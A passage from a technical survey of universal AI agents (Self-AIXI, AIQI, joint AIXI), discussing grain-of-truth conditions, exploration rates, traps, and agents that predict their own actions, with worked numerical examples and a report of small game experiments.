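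Suppose that in his example staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step and jumping in gives 0 on that step. Once in the water, the agent can swim to the other island and get 1 per step forever, or sink and get 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, jumping and swimming is worth 0.9. The agent knows all this, and in the water it would certainly choose to swim. But its self-model ζ gives swimming a probability of only one half, so it estimates the value of jumping at 0.45 and stays. Staying provides no evidence about what it would do in the water, so two policies that differ only in the water keep the same ratio of weights, as do two environments that differ only in what lever B does.

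The proof applies the condition to the shortfall of ζ, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on the island and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the water. The condition fails because it requires the shortfall in the water to be below 0.4/0.9, or 0.444. If ζ gave swimming a probability q, the shortfall in the water would be 1 − q, and the condition would require q to be above 0.556. The agent jumps when 0.9q exceeds 0.5, which is the same threshold. In this example, then, the condition amounts to assuming that the agent already gives swimming a high enough probability to jump. Catt and colleagues state the condition for the agent's real policy, and that version holds here because the agent would swim, but the agent still stays on the island, 0.4 short of the best value.

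Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes. They do fill another gap in the proof by using a reflective oracle to construct a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI's own policy.

Wyeth also tried a more transparent assumption, that the agent already gives a probability close to 1 to the true environment combined with its own policy. He later marked the theorem based on this assumption as broken, because the agent can still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. Planning the whole sequence, as AIXI does, would get the agent off the island. But Wyeth points out that an agent that assumes it will carry out its plans can't allow for something interfering with its actions, such as radiation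 damage to a robot's circuits.

### Random actions in place of the condition

Kim and Lee drop the condition and give Self-AIXI an exploration rate τ. The inequality for single actions then applies to every action, and its extension to sequences applies to every future the agent could bring about. As D goes to zero, the agent's estimates become accurate for all of them. After any of these futures, the best single change then gains the agent at most 2τ plus an error that goes to zero.

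To get from single changes to whole policies, Kim and Lee bound the shortfall after a history h by looking L steps ahead:

Δ(h) ≤ γ^L + G₀ + γG₁ + … + γ^(L−1)G_(L−1)

Here Δ is the agent's shortfall in the true environment, and G_l is the expected gain from the best single change l steps later, after actions the agent may rarely take. Discounting makes γ^L small, so a finite look-ahead is enough. Adding up the terms gives a long-run shortfall of at most 2τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2 for τ = 0.01 and 0.02 for τ = 0.001. The shortfall may persist because the agent never stops acting at random.

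On the island, an agent with τ = 0.01 jumps by accident after an average of 200 steps. It then swims with probability 0.995, and otherwise sinks by accident and drowns.

Wyeth uses a variant of this device. He assumes that outside interference gives every action a fixed minimum probability, which he calls "a free exploration rate".

### Learning action values without a model

Kim and Lee developed this proof for AIQI, their agent that predicts returns directly. The return from an action is the discounted reward over the next H steps:

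return at step t = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) rₜ₊H₋₁)

AIQI rounds returns down to a multiple of 1/M, so there are only M possible values. Each of its candidate rules gives a probability to each value, given the record and the present action. AIQI averages these probabilities with Bayesian weights and uses the mean of the resulting distribution as its estimate of the action's value. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it takes a random one.

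With H = 3, the return from step 19 depends on rewards up to step 21, so the agent doesn't yet know it at step 20. AIQI therefore keeps N separate mixtures, where N is at least H, and uses them in rotation, so each learns only from every Nth return. With N = 5, the mixture for step 20 learns from the returns of steps 15, 10 and 5. The agent knows all of these by step 18, since the return from step 15 depends only on rewards up to step 17. The N − H spare steps make it possible to prove something at step 18 about the predictions the agent would make at step 20, after actions it may not take.

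The grain-of-truth condition is stricter for AIQI than for an ordinary Bayesian agent. Each mixture must give positive weight to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the mixtures, so the condition refers to itself. A class built with a reflective oracle meets this condition.

If the condition holds in every environment of a class, then for any tolerance ε > 0 there are settings for which AIQI falls short of optimal behaviour by at most ε in the long run in all of them, with probability one. The proof divides ε into five equal parts. The table shows what this requires for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, where each part is 0.02.

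| Source of the shortfall | Requirement | With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | τ at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | τ at most 0.001 |
| Rounding of returns | M at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | At least 1,000 values |
| Rewards after H steps | Their share is at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | H = 66 |
| Limited look-ahead | γ^(N−H) at most ε/5 | N at least 104 |
| Errors in the predicted returns | A long enough record | No fixed number of steps |

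With two actions and τ = 0.001, each action is guaranteed only about one try every 2,000 steps on average. The required exploration rate is proportional to 1 − γ, so a more patient agent must explore less often. At γ = 0.99, the guarantee drops to about one try every 20,000 steps.

In the last row, where N = 104, the proof covers the next 39 steps, and a particular run of 39 actions may have a probability as low as 0.0005³⁹. The proof therefore applies only after the on-policy distance has fallen below about 10⁻¹²⁹, which takes a very long time. AIQI may do well long before that, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

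Lattimore and Hutter's result implies that no deterministic policy can have this guarantee for tolerances below 1/4. In their example, three "down" moves in a row unlock the better reward. AIQI keeps making such runs, but with τ = 0.001 it makes one by chance only about once in eight billion steps.

AIQI also comes within ε of the best possible value in the Bayesian mixture ξ, the value that AIXI maximises. The comparison uses the posterior after AIQI's own history, which includes the results of its random trials, so the two agents need not behave alike from the start. The guarantee holds for histories that AIQI itself produces and can fail for those another policy produces.

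The theorem also extends to several interacting AIQI agents, since each can treat the others as part of its environment. If each agent meets the grain-of-truth condition, their policies eventually form an ε-equilibrium, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion covers only the players' moves.

### Tests on three small games

Kim and Lee also built a runnable version of AIQI. It predicts returns with context tree weighting, an efficient method that averages over many models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of earlier bits. They compared it with Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI, which uses the same method to model the environment and simulates possible futures before each action.

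| Game | Horizon H | Values for the return (M) | Earlier bits used | Simulations per action for AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 32 | 200 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 42 | 200 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 13 | 96 | 40 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise plays at random. Kuhn poker has two players and three cards, and the players can only pass or bet. On the grid, the agent must reach a goal square.

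Each experiment used eight random seeds. AIQI began by acting almost entirely at random, with an exploration rate of 0.999. The rate was multiplied by 0.9999 at each step until it reached its minimum of 0.01 after about 46,000 steps. Kim and Lee plotted average reward against computing time and found that AIQI had the advantage in all three games.

The result is about computing time and doesn't show that AIQI learns more from the same experience. AIQI ran for 100,000 steps and the AIXI approximation for 10,000, because simulating futures is slow. Kim and Lee also reduced the number of simulations on the grid to keep the running time manageable. They note that the AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

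The experiments also don't test the theorem directly. They used N = H, which leaves out the spare steps that the proof needs, and far fewer than 1,000 values for the return. None of the three games contains a trap, because a lost round or hand is soon over and the agent can reverse a wrong move on the grid.

### What random trials cost

An agent with a constant exploration rate eventually enters any trap that stays within reach. If one wrong action leads into the trap, an agent with two actions and τ = 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 2,000 steps and a 0.7 per cent chance of avoiding it for 10,000. If it takes two wrong actions in a row, the average wait is about four million steps, and if it takes three, about eight billion. A hidden reward that requires the same number of unlikely actions takes just as long to find, because random actions are chosen without regard to their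 consequences.

The optimality criterion gives the loss little weight. Suppose B is a trap and the agent pulls A except by accident. The best policy is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the agent's own policy is worth 0.4975, because an accident is probably far off and discounting shrinks distant losses. After the accident, both values are 0. The agent therefore never falls short by more than 0.0025, far below the tolerance of 0.1. But over 10,000 steps it earns an average of about 990, while an agent that never pulls B earns 5,000.

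Other agents' reactions can also make random trials harmful. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma both play grim trigger with τ = 0.001, one of them defects by accident after about 1,000 rounds on average. Cooperation then ends, and each player's payoff falls permanently from 0.6 per round to about 0.3.

Thompson sampling explores less haphazardly, as do BayesExp and Inq, which add exploration designed to gain information. But Catt and colleagues point out that agents that eventually act optimally in every environment, whether on average over time or at almost every step, "die with certainty". They therefore compare Self-AIXI with AIXI instead of with the best policy for the true environment.

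Lowering the exploration rate over time can help the agent avoid a trap, but it can also keep the agent from learning that B is good. If the probability of a random pull of B is 1/(t + 1) at step t, these probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent is still certain to pull B at some point. If it is 1/(t + 1)², the chance that the agent never pulls B at random is exactly one half, whether B is a trap or good.

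## When the agent's own actions are part of what it predicts

Self-AIXI keeps one mixture of environments and another of policies, and updates them separately. An agent could instead use a single predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts, as Solomonoff's forecaster does for any other sequence. The agent would then condition the predictor on an action to predict what would follow from it.

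AIXI does not work this way. Its actions are inputs to the mixture ξ, which has a forecast for the result of every action, even if the agent has never tried it and the forecast is wrong. A joint predictor ρ averages over candidate universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as for the next percept. The forecast after history h and action a is a ratio:

ρ(e | ha) = ρ(hae) / ρ(ha)

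Considering an action also changes the weights of the candidates:

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

In Bayes' rule for environments, the policy factor cancels because it is the same for every candidate. Here each universe has its own policy factor, so the agent's action is evidence about how the world will respond.

### What merging guarantees

The true universe is the agent's real policy acting in the real environment. If the agent's prior gives this universe positive weight, its joint forecast of actions and percepts merges with the truth, by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a version of the theorem in which the forecast also merges after each action the agent takes, before the percept arrives. This doesn't extend to actions the agent could have taken but didn't.

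Suppose an agent goes right with probability 0.001 and would get a reward of 1 there. The predictor also gives going right a probability of 0.001, but gives probability 1 to a reward of 0 there. The event "the agent goes right and gets 1" has a true probability of 0.001 and a predicted probability of 0, so the joint distance for the next action and reward is only 0.001. Conditional on going right, the distance is 1. If the probability of going right shrinks to zero, the joint distance can also shrink to zero while the conditional distance stays at 1. The inequality for single actions is consistent with this, because it divides the joint distance by the probability of the action.

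As with a falling exploration rate, the error may remain if the probability of going right shrinks so fast that the agent goes right only finitely many times. If ρ gives going right a probability of exactly zero, the conditional forecast is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

### An agent that becomes certain it will go left

Consider an agent that chooses between left and right at every step and cares only about the next reward. Left always pays 0.5. Right would always pay 1, but the agent doesn't know this. Its predictor averages over three universes, all of which are correct about left:

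| Universe | Prior weight | Chance that the agent goes right | Reward on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | No forecast |
| Often right | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rarely right | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |

At first the predictor gives going right a probability of 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.07. Of this, 0.025 comes from the universe where right pays 1, so the agent expects 0.025/0.07, or 0.357, from going right. It goes left, and continues to do so:

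| Steps to the left so far | Joint distance from the truth, over the whole future | Predicted chance of going right next | Expected reward from going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 0.239 | 0.024 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | 0.0046 | 0.00046 | Below 10⁻¹² |

The grain of truth condition holds here because the hypothesis "always left" gives the true history distribution. The reward for going right doesn't affect this distribution, since the agent never goes right. After 50 steps the weight on "always left" is above 0.995, and the joint forecast is almost perfect.

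The expected reward from going right has meanwhile fallen almost to zero, although the agent has never observed the reward for going right. Each move left halves the weight of "often right" before rescaling, but removes only a tenth of the weight of "rarely right". After many moves, the forecast for going right comes almost entirely from "rarely right", the universe that gave the highest probability to the agent's moves left.

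A different prior makes the forecast move the other way. Suppose the "often right" universe now has weight 0.45 and pays 0 for going right, while the "rarely right" universe has weight 0.05 and pays 1. The expected reward from going right starts at 0.022 and reaches 0.576 after seven steps to the left. The agent goes right on the eighth step, and its own steps to the left are the only evidence that changed its forecast.

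### Joint AIXI

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses this design with Solomonoff's mixture as the predictor. The agent, called joint AIXI, applies the mixture to the interleaved sequence of actions and percepts, then plans optimally using the mixture's conditional forecasts of percepts. These forecasts are always defined because the mixture gives every finite history nonzero probability.

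A grain of truth is harder to guarantee when the agent also predicts its own actions. Its choices are harder to compute than any candidate in the class, so its history need not come from any of them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the predictor still learns to predict the percepts.

The joint predictor can fail even in a trivial environment, where each percept is one bit that copies the action just taken. A 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane can be used to show that, for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities the predictor gives to the correct percepts tends to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this because its product can never fall below the prior weight of the copying environment. AIXI's total logarithmic loss therefore stays within its error budget whatever the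 actions are, while the joint predictor's loss can grow without limit.

Solomonoff's mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if we rescale these probabilities to add up to one at every step, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, even if an adversary picks the actions. Its probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, provided the percepts never run out. The failure in the copying environment must therefore come from the missing probability. Along the bad sequence, the original predictor keeps assigning substantial probability to the sequence ending.

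They think the positive result, which covers only the actions in the record, is unlikely to extend to environments with chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad sequences, so their negative result doesn't show that the agent behaves badly in practice.

### Agents that predict themselves as part of a universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assumes a grain of truth at first and examines how agents with joint predictors would behave. Such an agent ignores the predictor's forecasts of its own actions and finds the policy with the highest value under the forecasts of percepts. The calculation needs a forecast after every action, so the framework requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every history and every next action a probability above zero. Including one candidate universe in which everything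 happens at random is enough to ensure this. The agent that always goes left therefore has a forecast for going right at every step, but the condition doesn't guarantee that the forecast is accurate.

An agent has reason to treat its own actions as evidence because other agents may resemble it. In one example, two agents that care only about the current round repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent gives prior weight α to the possibility that the other has exactly the same policy as its own, and 1 − α to the possibility that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior.

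Suppose both have defected in every round so far, and let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so. If the players are copies, only one policy has to fit the record, but if they are independent, two do. The odds in favour of a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m, and they rise as m falls. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 against an independent player, whatever that player does. So the agent cooperates once a copy is more likely than not, which requires

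α > m / (1 + m)

Suppose m is 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ after k rounds of mutual defection. With α = 0.2, the agents defect for three rounds. The threshold has then fallen to 0.175, so they cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 1/11 or less, they defect forever.

Cooperation depends on each agent's belief that if it defected, the other would too, and neither agent tests this belief after the third round. An ordinary Bayesian agent could also cooperate if it gave enough weight to an environment that copies its moves. It would then falsely believe that its cooperation causes the other's, even though the players move at the same time. The joint predictor only has to believe that the players are alike.

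### Forecasts after impossible actions

Once the agents always cooperate, a perfectly accurate predictor gives defection a probability of zero, so it has no forecast of what would follow defection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses a sequence of predictors that approach the accurate one but give every action a nonzero probability. It defines the missing forecast as the limit of their conditional forecasts.

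The agent's choice can depend on which sequence is used. Suppose each predictor in the sequence assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. Conditional on its own defection, the agent is then certain that the other defects, however small ε is. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates. Now suppose ε is instead the probability that the agent alone defects. Conditional on defecting, the agent is then certain that the other cooperates, so defecting is worth 3 and the agent defects. Both sequences approach the same accurate predictor as ε goes to zero, and as long as the agents cooperate, no observation is evidence for one over the other.

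The resulting solution concept, subjective embedded equilibrium, is like self-confirming equilibrium, except that each policy is a best reply to a joint predictor and its limit forecasts. In repeated games with known payoffs, agents with both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty come within any ε > 0 of such an equilibrium.

If the agents also have to learn their rewards, this equilibrium concept rules out almost nothing. For any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are predictors and limit forecasts that make those policies an equilibrium. Each predictor only has to forecast a low enough reward after any departure from the policy, as the dogmatic prior does.

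Agents can also plan k steps ahead and assume that they will then act as the predictor forecasts. The proof that a fixed k is eventually enough uses Self-AIXI theory's condition on untried actions, and the framework includes a proof that mixtures like Solomonoff's violate this condition. If k grows without limit, the condition isn't needed. In the island example, planning two steps ahead is enough. The agent compares swimming with sinking as part of its plan, so its doubts about whether it would swim no longer matter, and it jumps.

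The remaining task is to find a class of universes that contains its own agents. The framework's proposed predictor, a "reflective universal inductor", averages over programs that can consult the predictor itself through an oracle. It provably exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, and its predictions merge with the truth in every universe of its class. However, all agents with this oracle must share one prior, and they can only plan finitely many steps ahead. Reflective oracles have neither limit, but if a program might never halt, they may assign the probability of that happening to either output arbitrarily.

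### Planning one step at a time

In his forum proposal, Wyeth describes an agent, self-reflective AIXI, whose universal joint predictor has access to a reflective oracle. The oracle guarantees the grain of truth, so the ordinary merging results apply. For each available action, the agent conditions on that action and predicts everything that follows, including its own later behaviour. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

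The predictor gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so the agent can always condition on any action, even if it reads its own source code and becomes almost certain what it will do. But Wyeth leaves open what happens to the forecasts when learning drives the probability of an action very close to zero. He avoids the question by assuming that outside interference makes the agent explore at some rate without choosing to. He hasn't studied how the agent would play against copies of itself, where he expects a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle would be needed. The agent also has unlimited computing power, so it isn't a model of how a real machine should ration its computation.

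Wyeth shows that, with a reflective oracle, the joint mixture and Self-AIXI's pair of separate mixtures agree on the probability of every history up to a constant factor, and concludes that the choice between them is essentially an inductive bias. As with a change of universal machine, the constant factor does not prevent merging but can reverse the decision about an action the agent never takes. Two predictors that agree within a factor of 10 on every history can still differ by a factor of 100 in their conditional odds. For example, one might put the odds that right gives reward 1 at 10 to 1, and the other at 1 to 10.

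### An untested belief and an unstable one

Suppose an agent that treats its actions as inputs faces the same choice between left and right. It assigns weight 0.1 to the environment where right gives a reward of 1 and 0.9 to the one where right gives 0.

| | Actions as inputs | Actions as part of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward from going right at the start | 0.1 | 0.357 |
| After 50 steps to the left | 0.1 | Below 10⁻¹² |
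| What changes it while the agent goes left | Only links between left and right in the candidates | Also how often each candidate expected the agent to go right |
| If the agent is certain to go left | Still 0.1 | Undefined |

Both agents can go left forever and miss a reward of 1. If the agent treats its actions as inputs, the prior alone determines its mistaken belief about the untried action, and that belief never changes. If the agent predicts its actions and rewards jointly, the belief also depends on how the candidates link its habits to the rewards, and it can drift towards certainty even if the agent never tries the action.

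The drift is sometimes justified. If the agent goes left because its builders had already tried right and found nothing there, its habit is evidence that there is nothing on the right. Whether the agent should treat the habit as evidence depends on whether its prior correctly describes how its actions are linked to what is on the right, and it can't check that by going left.

Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that removes the drift. It splits each universe into a policy and an environment, keeps only the environment, and updates the weights only on percepts. In the example, we have to leave out "always left" because it gives no forecast for going right. The expected reward from going right then stays at 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The belief is now stable, but the agent still never tests it.
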